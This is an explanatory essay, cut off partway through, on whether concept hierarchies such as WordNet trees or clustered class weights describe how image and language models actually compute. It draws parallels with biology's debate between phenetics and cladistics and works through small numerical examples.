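# Whether concept hierarchies imposed on a model reflect how it computes

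## What it means for a hierarchy to match a network

A concept hierarchy arranges concepts from general to specific, such as animal, then mammal, then dog. It can be a tree, where every concept has one parent, or a graph in which a concept may have several. Researchers often explain a neural network by arranging the labels it can output, or patterns they have found inside it, into a tree. The tree is usually based on similarity. Cat and dog share a branch because the words mean similar things, or because the network stores similar numbers for them. Readers naturally take the tree as a description of the network's steps, in which it first identifies an animal and then determines which one, but similarity doesn't establish whether the network computes anything like "animal" as a step toward "cat".

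### From a picture to a label

An image classifier is a neural network that gives each picture one label from a fixed list. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, describe the calculation in two parts. First, many layers of arithmetic turn the picture into a list of numbers, h, called its embedding. Then a much simpler step gives each class k a score, using a list of class weights, w_k, of the same length as the embedding. The network multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and adds a constant, b_k, so the score is w_k · h + b_k. The network outputs the class with the highest score. A model like this, which scores all classes at once and has no explicit intermediate categories, is a flat classifier.

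Here is a made-up one with four classes, an embedding of six numbers and all constants at zero. (Real embeddings run to hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the numbers rarely have such tidy names.)

| Class weights | fur | paws | face | metal | windows | wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| car | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| plane | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

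The "face" number is positive for a short face and negative for a long muzzle. Suppose a photograph of a cat produces 1 for fur, paws and face, and 0 for the rest. Then cat scores 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, dog scores 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, and car and plane each score 0.

A language model ends in the same way. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines it as a system that gives a probability to every possible next word. Its layers turn the text so far into an embedding, and a table holds one row of weights for each word or word fragment in the vocabulary. Multiplying the two gives a score for each row. The softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing each result by their sum. It would turn the scores for the cat photograph into 0.87 for cat, 0.12 for dog, and less than 0.01 each for car and plane. So whatever holds for the class weights of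 "cat" and "dog" in a classifier has a counterpart in the word rows of a language model.

Jurafsky and Martin also give an example of how such a model could learn a hierarchy from plain text. A sentence that lists roses, dahlias and peonies and ends in "flowers" is evidence that all three are kinds of flower, and a model trained to predict the last word can learn this. Whether it then uses "flower" as a step when it predicts something about roses depends on its decision structure, meaning the intermediate quantities a network computes on the way to an output and how later ones depend on earlier ones.

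### Where the trees come from

The usual reference for hierarchies made by people is WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning. In *WordNet*, Miller (1995) explains that sets of synonyms represent concepts and that links record the relations between them. One kind of link means "is a kind of" and runs from sugar maple to maple, from maple to tree, and from tree to plant. A noun concept usually has just one concept directly above it, so these links arrange the nouns in a hierarchy. But some concepts have more than one, such as dog, which is under both canine and domestic animal. The full noun network is therefore a graph rather than a tree, and turning it into a tree requires dropping some links.

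ImageNet is a large collection of photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes. According to *Hypernym Bias* (Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin, 2025), its makers organised the classes by WordNet, hoping this would help people build better classification algorithms. Every ImageNet classifier therefore has a ready-made label taxonomy, a concept hierarchy whose lowest members are the classes the model can output.

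Psychologists and linguists at Princeton began WordNet in 1985, drawing on research into how people store words. They didn't use information about any classifier to build its taxonomy. A tree based on the similarity of label names doesn't use any either. For instance, someone might embed the words "cat", "dog", "car" and "plane" with a language model and group the close ones. The tree would be the same for an excellent image classifier, a terrible one, and one with random weights, as long as the labels were the same.

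An induced hierarchy at least starts from the model, since it comes from clustering the model's own class weights or embeddings. *NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) uses one to build neural-backed decision trees, which replace a network's last layer with a tree. It uses this hierarchy instead of WordNet because WordNet groups classes by meaning rather than appearance. WordNet puts bird nearer to cat than to plane because birds and cats are both animals, but in photographs a bird against the sky looks more like a plane. *HCL-FF* (2026) uses the same method to build a class hierarchy for training a different kind of network. *Computing Class Hierarchies from Classifiers* (2021) instead starts from the confusion matrix, the table of how often a model gives each wrong label for each right one.

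Agglomerative clustering starts with each class in its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups. A common measure of similarity is cosine similarity, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two rows of weights, divided by the product of the rows' lengths. Each row in the table above has length 3 (for cat, the square root of 4 + 4 + 1), so the divisor is always 9.

1. Cat and dog give (4 + 4 − 1)/9 = 0.78. Car and plane give (2 + 4 − 2)/9 = 0.44. The other four pairs have no non-zero entries in common and give 0. Merge cat with dog.
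2. Compare the new group with the classes that remain, taking the average over its members. Its similarity to car is 0 and to plane 0, while car and plane still stand at 0.44. Merge car with plane.
3. Two groups remain. Merge them, and the tree is complete, with cat and dog on one branch and car and plane on the other.

The tree is sensible, but the procedure always returns one, whatever the numbers. Papyan and colleagues trained image classifiers well past the point where training errors had nearly vanished, and found that the class weights drifted towards equal lengths and equal angles. At that limit, with four classes, every pair has a cosine of −1/3, so no two classes are closer than any others. The algorithm would still produce a full tree, and the tie-breaking rule would determine its branches. Short of the limit, small leftover differences determine them. Different rules for comparing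 groups can also produce different trees from the same weights. Averaging is one such rule, while *HCL-FF* uses Ward linkage, which makes whichever merge adds least to the spread within groups.

The algorithm also doesn't name the groups it finds. It outputs the group {cat, dog}, and the reader supplies the word "animal". Wan and colleagues automated the naming by giving each inner node the most specific WordNet concept that covers all the classes beneath it. They acknowledge that this works badly for some groups, such as pencil and wire (both cylindrical) or fish and boat (both associated with water), because WordNet has few concepts for shapes and settings.

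### Four claims in one sentence

"The model has this hierarchy" can mean at least four things.

1. The error claim: when the model is wrong, its wrong answer tends to be close to the right one in the tree.
2. The geometry claim: classes that are close in the tree have similar weights or embeddings.
3. The substitution claim: a tree can replace the model and give the same answers. Classifying by tree traversal means starting at the root and choosing one branch at each node until a single class is left.
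4. The mechanism claim: the model computes the parent category and uses it to reach the child.

Only the mechanism claim is about decision structure, and the four-class network shows that the others can hold without it.

Take its errors. If the cat faces away from the camera, the face number drops to 0, cat and dog tie at 4, and the slightest disturbance turns the output into "dog". A car with a large spoiler might register 0.5 on wings, and then it scores 3.5 as a car and 4 as a plane. Mistakes stay on the right branch. Real classifiers behave like this too: Malashin and colleagues note that errors fall more often between related classes, such as two species of animal or two types of vehicle. (Some of that is cheap. Even a wrong label picked at random for the cat would be "dog" one time in three. That is why a careful comparison includes a shuffled hierarchy, which keeps the tree's shape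 but assigns the classes to it at random. Malashin and colleagues built their control in this spirit, from random groups of the same sizes as the WordNet ones.)

The geometry claim also holds, since the tree was produced by clustering the weights. For substitution, each parent gets the average of its children's weights, as in Wan and colleagues' method. The animal node then has 2 for fur, 2 for paws and 0 elsewhere, and the vehicle node has 1.5 for metal, 2 for windows and 0.5 for wings. On the clear cat photograph, the animal node scores 4 and the vehicle node 0, so traversal goes to the animal branch, where cat scores 5 and dog 3. The tree gives the same answer as the flat network here and on every other picture whose cues all come from one side of the tree.

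The flat network, however, computes four scores in parallel from the same six numbers, and none of them depends on a higher category. It doesn't compute an animal score. Someone created the animal node by averaging two rows of a table.

A second network does have the step. It first computes A = 2 × fur + 2 × paws, then computes cat as A + face and dog as A − face, and treats the vehicles as before. Its scores are identical to the flat network's on every possible picture, so it makes the same mistakes and the same tree can replace it equally well. Unlike the flat network, however, it has a quantity that stands for the parent, A, which an experimenter can change. Setting A to 0 during the cat photograph lowers cat from 5 to 1 and dog from 3 to −1. Changing a model's internal activity and observing how its output changes is called an intervention.

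Geometry is an even less reliable guide here. The last step of the second network takes A and face as inputs, with weights 1 and 1 for cat and 1 and −1 for dog. The cosine of those two rows is 0, no higher than that of cat and car, so clustering would miss the animal branch even though the network computes it. Measuring A in units four times as large would change its weight in both rows to 4 and raise the cosine to 0.88, although the calculation would be the same.

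A sceptic could fairly argue that, with only these four classes, fur and paws together are the animal category, because setting both to 0 in the flat network lowers cat and dog just as setting A to 0 does in the other network. But then the claim is only about two cues that happen to occur together in this set of labels, since a goldfish is an animal with neither fur nor paws.

There are reasons to think the gap exists outside toy examples. Wan and colleagues observe that ordinary training teaches a network to separate the classes but not the inner nodes of a tree. For language models, Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive tree-like geometry from how often pairs of words appear together alone, and conclude that such geometry need not reflect any mechanism specific to hierarchies.

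### Faithful and plausible explanations

The standard terms for this gap come from research on language systems. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that plausibility doesn't depend on whether the model was right or whether the explanation is faithful. A concept hierarchy offered as an account of how a model decides is faithful to the extent that the model's decision process has that structure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses this definition of faithfulness, and warns that a fluent, persuasive explanation can miss the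 intermediate computations that influenced the output.

Jacovi and Goldberg use a hypothetical system to show that an explanation can help users even if it has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. The system explains each answer by highlighting words in the text. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights because the nonsensical ones would alert them to errors. Jacovi and Goldberg also give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's actual reasoning. This mistake could do serious harm, and they argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in such a setting.

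People can easily mistake a familiar tree for a faithful one. They already group cats with dogs, so a tree that does the same looks correct, even if they haven't asked what it is supposed to describe. If the node names come from WordNet, some of that familiarity comes from the people who built WordNet. Checking the tree against WordNet doesn't test its faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against testing faithfulness with human judgements or human-provided right answers, since both pull the test towards what people think the model should do, and WordNet is a human-provided answer of that kind. A faithful hierarchy might well contain groupings that look odd to people, such as pencil next to wire.

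In at least one evaluation scheme, similarity is a measure of readability rather than faithfulness. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) estimates how readable a concept inside a language model is from the similarity of the words that activate it most, in one version using the cosine between the words' embeddings. It assesses faithfulness by disturbing the concept inside the model and measuring how much the output changes.

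Some authors use "faithful" for what is really the substitution claim. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *UFO*, count an explanation as faithful if it mimics the model's output. The stricter version requires it to match all the scores, and the looser version only the winning label. Even by that standard, explanations that were easier to read were less faithful. When they used 16 concepts to explain a network that sorts scenes into indoor and outdoor, the average gap between the explanation's outputs and the network's was 0.93 with continuous concept values and 4.20 with yes-or-no labels. Jacovi and Goldberg call this kind of mimicry fidelity, and trace its use as a test of faithfulness to the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They list the assumption without arguing for it, and the two four-class networks above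 are a counterexample, since they have identical scores but different steps.

Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no strictly faithful explanation will be found. They call for assessing how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks, models or regions of the input. For example, a hierarchy could correctly describe how a network separates animals from vehicles but be wrong about everything below that split.

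## What biologists learned from classifying by similarity

A crocodile looks much more like a lizard than like a bird, but its closest living relatives are birds. Anyone who arranges species in a tree therefore has to decide whether the tree should record how alike the species are or how recently they shared an ancestor. Biologists argued over this from the late 1950s into the 1980s. They disagreed partly about what classifications are for and partly about when similarity reveals the process that produced it. Anyone who clusters a network's class weights faces the second question too, except that the process is computation rather than descent.

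### Three schools

The case for classifying by similarity came largely from outsiders. According to Sterner's *Well-Structured Biology* (2014), three small groups independently arrived at the same idea and published their founding papers within thirteen months, in 1957 and 1958. Peter Sneath, a medical researcher, was classifying 38 strains of bacteria and found that taxonomists stressed some traits over others for no clear reason. Robert Sokal, who knew statistics and had no particular interest in taxonomy, bet that he could classify organisms better with mathematics than his colleagues could by eye. One colleague, the bee specialist Charles Michener, gave him data on 122 traits of 98 species and accepted the result as a slight improvement on his own classification. Neither man had expected the method to leave out evolution, and they took a couple of years to realise that it did.

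Sokal and Sneath set out a general method in *Principles of Numerical Taxonomy* (1963). A taxonomist records many traits, leaving out only those that follow logically from others, and gives them all equal weight. A formula computes the similarity between each pair of organisms from these traits, and a clustering algorithm builds a tree from the similarities. Each stage uses only the output of the one before, and the taxonomist considers ancestry only after the tree is finished. Biologists call this approach phenetics. Sokal and Sneath considered such methods "equally applicable to concepts and entities other than organisms", and clustering a network's class weights uses much the same method.

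The pheneticists' best argument was that taxonomists can observe similarity but have to infer ancestry. Nobody saw the lineages of crocodiles and birds split, and many groups have left few fossils or none. A taxonomist who stresses the traits that mattered in evolution needs to know the history already, and then cites the same traits as evidence for it. Phenetics avoids this circularity, and two people who use the same measurements and formulas get the same tree, even if one of them knows nothing about the animals. Sokal and Sneath also expected the tree to change less as data accumulated, since they thought of the recorded traits as a sample from a much larger number in the genome.

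Evolutionary taxonomy, the established school, had no such recipe. Ernst Mayr, one of its leaders, wanted a classification to reflect both the branching of lineages and how much each had changed since. He accepted that crocodiles and birds are close relatives, but he ranked birds separately because they had changed so much, and left crocodiles with the lizards among the reptiles. Such groups are useful because someone who knows lizards can guess much more about how a crocodile's body works than about how a sparrow's does. But readers can't tell from the classification whether crocodiles are grouped with lizards because of ancestry or likeness, and taxonomists balanced the two by expert judgement. Sterner quotes George Gaylord Simpson, another leader of the school, who listed the steps in a taxonomist's work and admitted to much "overlapping, jumping, and backtracking" among them.

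Willi Hennig, a German entomologist, argued for classifying by ancestry alone. In his system, now called cladistics, a proper group contains an ancestor and all its descendants, so reptiles without birds aren't a proper group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phylogenetic Inference* explains that no branch of the tree leads to just the members of an incomplete group, so such a group has no history of its own and can't be used to explain things in the way a whole branch can.

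Hennig also restricted the evidence for grouping species to shared derived traits, meaning traits that are new relative to the common ancestor of all the species being compared. Crocodiles and lizards both lack feathers, but so did the common ancestor of crocodiles, lizards and birds, so this similarity isn't evidence that crocodiles and lizards are especially closely related. Crocodiles and birds both have a four-chambered heart and lizards don't, which suggests that it arose in the line leading to crocodiles and birds after the lizards' line had split off.

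To find out which traits are new, taxonomists compare the group with an outgroup, a species they already believe is outside it. This brings back some of the circularity that bothered the pheneticists. According to Sterner, Hennig replied that researchers go back and forth between the tree and the traits, using each to correct the other, and that this can be sound research even though it looks logically circular.

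Traits can also mislead by arising more than once, as warm-bloodedness did in birds and mammals. Cladists usually deal with this by choosing the tree that needs the fewest separate origins of traits, a rule called parsimony. Farris (1983), in *The Logical Basis of Phylogenetic Analysis*, defended parsimony as a rule about explanation. A family tree explains a resemblance if the animals could have inherited it from a common ancestor. Each extra origin makes some resemblance a coincidence, so the tree with the fewest extra origins explains the most.

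### Ten traits

In an example with ten yes/no traits, a crocodile and a bird share two, including a four-chambered heart. Six others, including feathers and wings, are unique to the bird, and the crocodile and the lizard each have one unique trait. The outgroup lacks all ten, so "yes" is the derived state for every trait.

| | Traits 1–2 | Traits 3–8 | Trait 9 | Trait 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| crocodile | yes | no | yes | no |
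| bird | yes | yes | no | no |
| lizard | no | no | no | yes |
| outgroup | no | no | no | no |

Crocodile and lizard differ in 4 traits, crocodile and bird in 7, and bird and lizard in 9. Agglomerative clustering joins the closest pair first, so it groups crocodile with lizard. Grouping by shared derived traits puts crocodile with bird instead, and so does parsimony. If crocodile and bird share a branch, each of the ten traits has to arise only once. Either of the other two trees requires twelve changes, because the two shared traits must each arise twice, or arise once and then disappear in one line.

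Clustering goes wrong here because of the six traits that only the bird has. They are no evidence about whether the bird is closer to the crocodile or the lizard, but they make it very different from both. The crocodile and lizard are grouped together mainly because neither has changed much. More data of the same kind wouldn't help. With a thousand traits in the same proportions, the differences would be 400, 700 and 900, and clustering would still join the crocodile and the lizard. The two kinds of tree look alike on paper, but the textbook chapter *Cladistics* notes that cladists are usually careful to distinguish theirs from the dendrograms of numerical taxonomy.

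### What counts as a trait

Even when all traits are weighted equally, the result depends on how the taxonomist lists them. Suppose another taxonomist regards feathers, wings and the bird's other four novelties as parts of one adaptation to flight, and records them as a single trait. Crocodile and bird now differ in 2 traits, while each differs from the lizard in 4, so clustering joins crocodile with bird. Sokal and Sneath's ban on logically redundant traits doesn't settle which list is right, since having feathers doesn't logically imply having wings.

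The philosopher David Hull doubted that taxonomists could start from observation alone. Before they can compare a bird's wing with a crocodile's foreleg, they have to decide that the two are versions of the same part, and that decision usually requires some biological theory.

Nelson Goodman, another philosopher, argued in 1972 that calling any two things similar conveys little until someone adds in what respect. A bystander at an airport may think two suitcases alike because of their shape and colour, while the pilot cares more about their weight, and the passengers about who owns them and where they are going. Which suitcases are most alike depends on who is comparing them and why.

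Satosi Watanabe had proved a version of this in the 1960s. If every possible selection from the four animals in the table counts as a trait, including all of them and none of them, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 traits, because each animal is either in or out. Of these, 4 apply to both crocodile and bird, because the lizard and the outgroup can each be in or out, and another 4 apply to neither. Crocodile and bird therefore agree on 8 of the 16 traits, and so does every other pair. For n things, every pair has 2ⁿ⁻² traits in common. Watanabe called this the ugly duckling theorem, because by this count an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

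Similarity can still be useful, since people don't normally count "is a crocodile or a lizard" as a trait alongside "has feathers". But a measure can find some pairs closer than others only if it favours some traits, and the reason for favouring them has to come from outside the measure. Hennig favoured newer traits because old ones contain no information about recent branching. The cosine between two rows of class weights favours whatever numbers happen to make up the embedding, in whatever units training left them. Changing those units can alter the cosine without altering any output, as it did for the animal quantity A.

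### The right tree from the same distances

Clustering misplaced the crocodile, but the distances contained enough information to place it correctly. Farris describes how biologists fit a tree to distances. They give each branch a length, and the distance between two species is the sum of the lengths along the path that connects them. The distances from the ten traits fit such a tree exactly. The bird's own branch has length 6, the crocodile's and the lizard's each have length 1, the outgroup's has length 0, and the branch leading to the crocodile and bird together has length 2.

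Three species aren't enough to find this tree, because there is only one way to connect three tips if nobody knows where the root is. Four species allow three arrangements, and the four-point condition distinguishes them. Divide the species into two pairs in each possible way, and add the distances within the pairs. The outgroup differs from the lizard in 1 trait, from the crocodile in 3 and from the bird in 8, so the sums are:

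- outgroup with lizard, crocodile with bird: 1 + 7 = 8
- outgroup with crocodile, lizard with bird: 3 + 9 = 12
- outgroup with bird, crocodile with lizard: 8 + 4 = 12

If the distances come from a tree, the two largest sums are equal and the smallest belongs to the correct pairing. In the correct pairing, each pair sits on its own side of the middle branch, so neither path crosses it. In the other two pairings, both paths cross it, which adds its length twice. The branch's length is therefore half the difference between 12 and 8, or 2, which is the number of derived traits that crocodile and bird share. The calculation used only distances, but placing the root still requires the outgroup.

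Adding the outgroup doesn't rescue clustering. The algorithm first joins outgroup and lizard, then adds the crocodile, and leaves the bird until last.

Clustering is guaranteed to succeed only if the distances meet a stricter condition. They must be ultrametric, meaning that among any three species, the two largest distances are equal. This happens when all the species have changed by the same amount since their common ancestor, as they would if they evolved at the same constant rate. Suppose crocodile, bird and lizard had each gained eight new traits, two of them shared by crocodile and bird. Then crocodile and bird would differ in 12 traits, each would differ from the lizard in 16, and clustering would find the right pair. The distances were also ultrametric (2, 4 and 4) when the taxonomist counted flight as one trait, and clustering found the right pair then too. Small departures from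 the condition don't affect the result unless they change which groups are closest.

According to Farris, the clustering rule biologists used most to infer ancestry was UPGMA, the averaging rule from the cat-and-dog example. It looks for the ultrametric tree that best fits the data, so anyone who reads its output as a family tree assumes nearly equal rates of change. Even a constant average rate may not be enough, because chance makes some lineages change more than others. There are also many ways to compute similarity from traits, so rates that look constant on one measure may not on another.

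Biologists who worked with molecules replied, reasonably, that similar species in their data generally did have recent common ancestors. Farris accepted this correlation but did not think it justified inferring relationships from similarity. The correlation had exceptions, and someone who infers every relationship from similarity cannot tell which cases they are.

Comparing species in pairs also counts a single event many times. Farris imagines a trait that 20 species share. If a tree divides them into two separate groups of ten, the trait needs one extra origin, and 100 pairs of species share it by coincidence. If the tree scatters all 20 species, the trait needs 19 extra origins, but only 190 pairs share it by coincidence. The first extra origin alone produces more than half of those 190 pairs, so the tree with the fewest coincidental pairs may not be the tree with the fewest origins.

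### When more data makes things worse

Felsenstein (1978) proved in *Cases in which Parsimony or Compatibility Methods Will be Positively Misleading* that parsimony can converge on the wrong tree as the number of traits grows. One version of the proof has four species and two-state traits that can change in either direction. In the true tree, A belongs with B, and C belongs with D. Each trait changes with probability P on the long branches leading to A and C, and with probability Q on the other three branches, including the middle one.

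Only traits that divide the species two against two affect the choice of tree. If P is 0.4 and Q is 0.1, Felsenstein's formulas imply that 6.8% of traits will group A with B and C with D, which supports the true tree. But 12.4% will group A with C and B with D, mostly because A and C changed independently, and 5.2% will show the remaining split. With a few dozen traits, parsimony might still choose the true tree by chance, but with a hundred thousand it will almost certainly choose the wrong one.

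Parsimony converges on the true tree only if P² ≤ Q(1 − Q), and this example fails that condition because 0.16 is greater than 0.09. When both probabilities are small, the condition roughly means that one change on the short middle branch must be at least as likely as two separate changes on the long ones. Biologists now call this failure long-branch attraction. Unequal amounts of change cause it, as they did the error with the crocodile, but there one long branch separated the bird from its relative, whereas here two long branches lead parsimony to group species that aren't closely related.

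Raw distances fail on the same example. They don't count traits that changed twice and ended up where they started, which are most common on long branches. The expected sums in the four-point calculation are 0.84 for the true pairing, 0.73 for A with C and B with D, and 0.87 for the third pairing, so the smallest sum belongs to a wrong tree. A correction replaces d, the fraction of traits in which two species differ, with −ln(1 − 2d). The sums then become 3.67 for the true pairing and 4.11 for each of the others, so the smallest sum belongs to the true tree. But the correction depends on knowing that all the traits follow the same probabilities.

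Felsenstein suggested maximum likelihood as a solution. It chooses the tree and the rates of change that would make the observed traits most probable, and it converges on the true tree if the model of evolution is correct. He admitted that taxonomists would hardly ever have a model they could believe, and that parsimony also converges on the true tree when parallel changes are rare. He still thought that methods should be considered "guilty until proven innocent".

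Farris replied that a proof about an unrealistic model shows little about real animals. Taxonomists examine structures closely and sometimes discover that two similar-looking ones are different structures, as they did with the eyes of octopuses and vertebrates. The model instead treats traits as random draws from a pool in which all of them change at the same rate. Felsenstein had anticipated the complaint about realism and called it "a confession of ignorance" if critics offered no better model.

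Farris also denied that parsimony requires coincidences to be rare. Suppose ten traits group species X with Y, and one groups Y with Z. If ten of the eleven are coincidences, the genuine one is still more likely to be among the ten that group X with Y. If all eleven are coincidences, the traits give no evidence for either grouping. On this argument, frequent coincidences can weaken the case for the most parsimonious tree but can't make another tree the better choice.

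The argument works if each trait is equally likely to be the genuine one. In Felsenstein's example they aren't equally likely, because the long branches make one particular coincidence more common than the true signal. So a large number of coincidences doesn't by itself undermine parsimony, but a pattern in them can. Finding out whether real data contain such a pattern requires some knowledge of how the traits changed.

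### Describing the pattern first

Some cladists, including Norman Platnick and Colin Patterson, preferred to leave the evolutionary process out of classification. These pattern cladists accepted common ancestry, but argued that a classification can't test a theory of evolution if it presupposes the theory. Brady, in *On the Independence of Systematics*, found a precedent in Darwin, who took the hierarchy of groups that earlier biologists had established and used it as evidence for a theory that could explain it.

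Pattern cladists still differ from pheneticists because they group species by distinctive traits rather than by total likeness. They can also check whether a tree fits the data. *Parsimony, Hierarchy, and Biological Implications* describes a cladogram, the branching diagram of cladistics, as a hypothesis that may fail to bring the data into hierarchical form. In the paper's example of perfect fit, each trait appears only once in the diagram, and every repeat is a violation. The ten traits fit the crocodile-and-bird tree perfectly, while each of the other trees has two violations. A dendrogram without a measure of fit does not show such mismatches.

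Hull's objection applies to pattern cladists too, since they need some theory to decide what counts as one trait. A more specific problem is long-branch attraction, which can make the tree that best fits the traits wrong about ancestry. Pattern cladists can accept this if they use the tree only to describe the traits. Similarly, the geometry claim about a network can be true even if the mechanism claim is false.

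### Classes without ancestors

A tree of class weights is evidence about a network's steps only if we assume some link between the two, just as biologists must assume equal rates of evolution to infer ancestry from similarity. One such assumption would be that classes that share an intermediate quantity have more similar weights than classes that don't. This can fail for the same reason that clustering failed on the bird. If a network recognises dogs by an animal quantity plus a very large weight on a cue specific to dogs, that weight can put dog far from cat even though both depend on the animal quantity.

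Before drawing a tree, researchers can use the four-point condition to check whether a set of class weights resembles one. In the limit Papyan and colleagues described, all classes are equally far apart, so the three sums that the condition compares are equal for any four classes. The middle branch of a tree joining those four classes then has length zero, which means the distances don't group them.

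Passing the check proves less for a network than it would in biology. In the flat network with four classes, the squared distance between the class weights is 4 for cat and dog, 10 for car and plane, and 18 for every other pair. The three sums are 14, 36 and 36, and the distances are also ultrametric. A biologist who found such a pattern across many traits could reasonably infer common descent, and Farris argues that only inheritance explains the nested pattern of organisms' traits. But the flat network has no animal score, and it shows this pattern only because its related classes share cues.

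Biologists knew there was a history to recover, because crocodiles and birds share a common ancestor however they are classified. The classes in a network have no such ancestry, since the weights for "cat" aren't a modified copy of earlier weights for "animal". A network might compute no parent category, or several overlapping ones, and in either case no tree would describe its decision structure correctly.

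Researchers who study networks can also intervene, whereas biologists can't alter the common ancestor of crocodiles and birds and watch what happens to its descendants. It may be hard to work out which quantity in a network, if any, stands for "animal", but the calculation is open to inspection, so researchers have less reason to settle for similarity. Interventions can also find the exceptions that worried Farris. Even if similarity matched decision structure for most classes in a network, finding the exceptions would require a test that doesn't rely on similarity.

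## What theory says: outputs fit every tree, and training favours some

A classifier's output probabilities are the easiest evidence to get, but they fit every tree equally well. How a network learns is more informative. An exact theory describes the order in which one simple kind of network learns distinctions, and with the right training data that order follows a tree.

### The same probabilities on any tree

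To put a classifier's output on a tree, Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Making Better Mistakes*, give each node the total probability of the classes beneath it. The probability of a branch is its own total divided by the total of the node above. A class's probability is then the product of these fractions along its path:

p(C) = p(C⁽⁰⁾ | C⁽¹⁾) × p(C⁽¹⁾ | C⁽²⁾) × … × p(C⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾ | C⁽ʰ⁾)

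Here C⁽⁰⁾ is the class, C⁽¹⁾ is its parent, and C⁽ʰ⁾ is the root. Suppose a classifier gives a picture probabilities of 0.4 for cat, 0.3 for dog, 0.2 for car and 0.1 for plane. One tree could sensibly pair cat with dog and car with plane, while another could pair cat with car.

| Tree | Total for cat's branch | Cat's share of the branch | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| {cat, dog} / {car, plane} | 0.7 | 0.4/0.7 = 0.57 | 0.4 |
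| {cat, car} / {dog, plane} | 0.6 | 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 | 0.4 |

Both give 0.4 because the branch's total appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, and cancels. The same happens for every class on every tree. Four classes allow 15 trees with two branches at each node, and for ImageNet's 1,000 classes the number of such trees has more than 2,800 digits. Output probabilities alone therefore can't show which tree a network computed, or whether it computed one at all.

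The way probabilities change when one class's score rises doesn't show whether a network chooses first between animals and vehicles and then between cat and dog. If it does, raising the score for plane should lower the animal total without affecting cat's share of it. But a flat classifier with a softmax behaves the same way, because cat's share of {cat, dog} is e^cat/(e^cat + e^dog), where each exponent is that class's score, and plane's score doesn't appear. It doesn't appear in cat's share of {cat, car} either, so the senseless tree that pairs cat with car passes the same test.

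Some networks do compute the fractions. Bertinetto and colleagues describe early language models that used a tree of classifiers, in one case to save computation. They also describe YOLOv2, an object detector that has a separate softmax for each group of siblings in a pruned version of WordNet. Multiplying the fractions produces an ordinary list of class probabilities, which a flat classifier could also output.

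The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is also the same for every tree. It is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct class, so "dog" and "plane" are equally wrong answers for a cat. If the cat has probability 0.4, the loss is 0.92. The first tree splits this into 0.36 for the animal branch and 0.56 for choosing cat within it, and the second splits it into 0.51 and 0.41. Bertinetto and colleagues make the loss depend on the tree by giving the terms different weights. If the lower choice counts half as much as the upper one, the two losses become 0.64 and 0.71. With equal weights, their loss is just cross-entropy. So if ordinary training favours some tree, the reason must lie in the data or in how the network learns from them.

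### Choosing one branch at a time

The factorisation keeps every branch, while tree traversal takes the most probable branch at each node and discards the rest. Traversal is a stronger hypothesis about the network because it can give the wrong answer. Suppose the probabilities are 0.35 for cat, 0.05 for dog, 0.3 for car and 0.3 for plane. The flat classifier picks cat. But vehicles total 0.6 and animals 0.4, so traversal takes the vehicle branch and can't return to cat.

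The senseless tree does better on this picture. The pair {cat, car} has a probability of 0.65, so traversal goes to that pair and then chooses cat. A single matching answer is therefore weak evidence for a tree. It is no evidence when one class has more than half of the probability, because that class's branch then always outweighs the others combined, and traversal reaches the class on every tree.

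This guarantee applies when each node gets the total probability of its classes. It doesn't apply to Wan and colleagues' method, which averages the children's logits to score a parent. If the flat classifier gives probabilities of 0.6 for cat, 0.01 for dog, 0.2 for car and 0.19 for plane, dog's very low logit pulls the animal average below the vehicle average. Traversal then takes the vehicle branch and misses cat, which the flat classifier favours by a wide margin.

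A mismatch is limited evidence too, because it only shows that the network didn't use that rule to select a single branch. The network could still compute parent categories and combine them with other information.

### How a network learns broad distinctions first

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) studies networks that receive an item, such as a canary, and predict its features. The network multiplies the input x by one table of weights, W¹, and the result by another, W², so its output is W²W¹x. This is a deep linear network, meaning that it has more than one layer and that the layers only multiply and add. The second layer changes how the network learns without expanding what it can compute, since a single table could give the same outputs.

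Saxe and colleagues simulated learning on four items. Each item had one feature common to all four, one shared with just one other item and one of its own.

| | grows | moves | has roots | flies | swims | has bark | has petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| canary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| oak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| rose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

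Counting shared features gives a four-by-four similarity matrix. Each item shares 3 features with itself, 2 with its partner and 1 with each of the others. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the patterns across items that it only scales, and the eigenvalues are the scaling factors. For example, the pattern 1, 1, −1, −1 separates animals from plants. Multiplying it by the canary's row gives 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3, and every other row gives 3 times that item's entry in the pattern, so the eigenvalue is 3.

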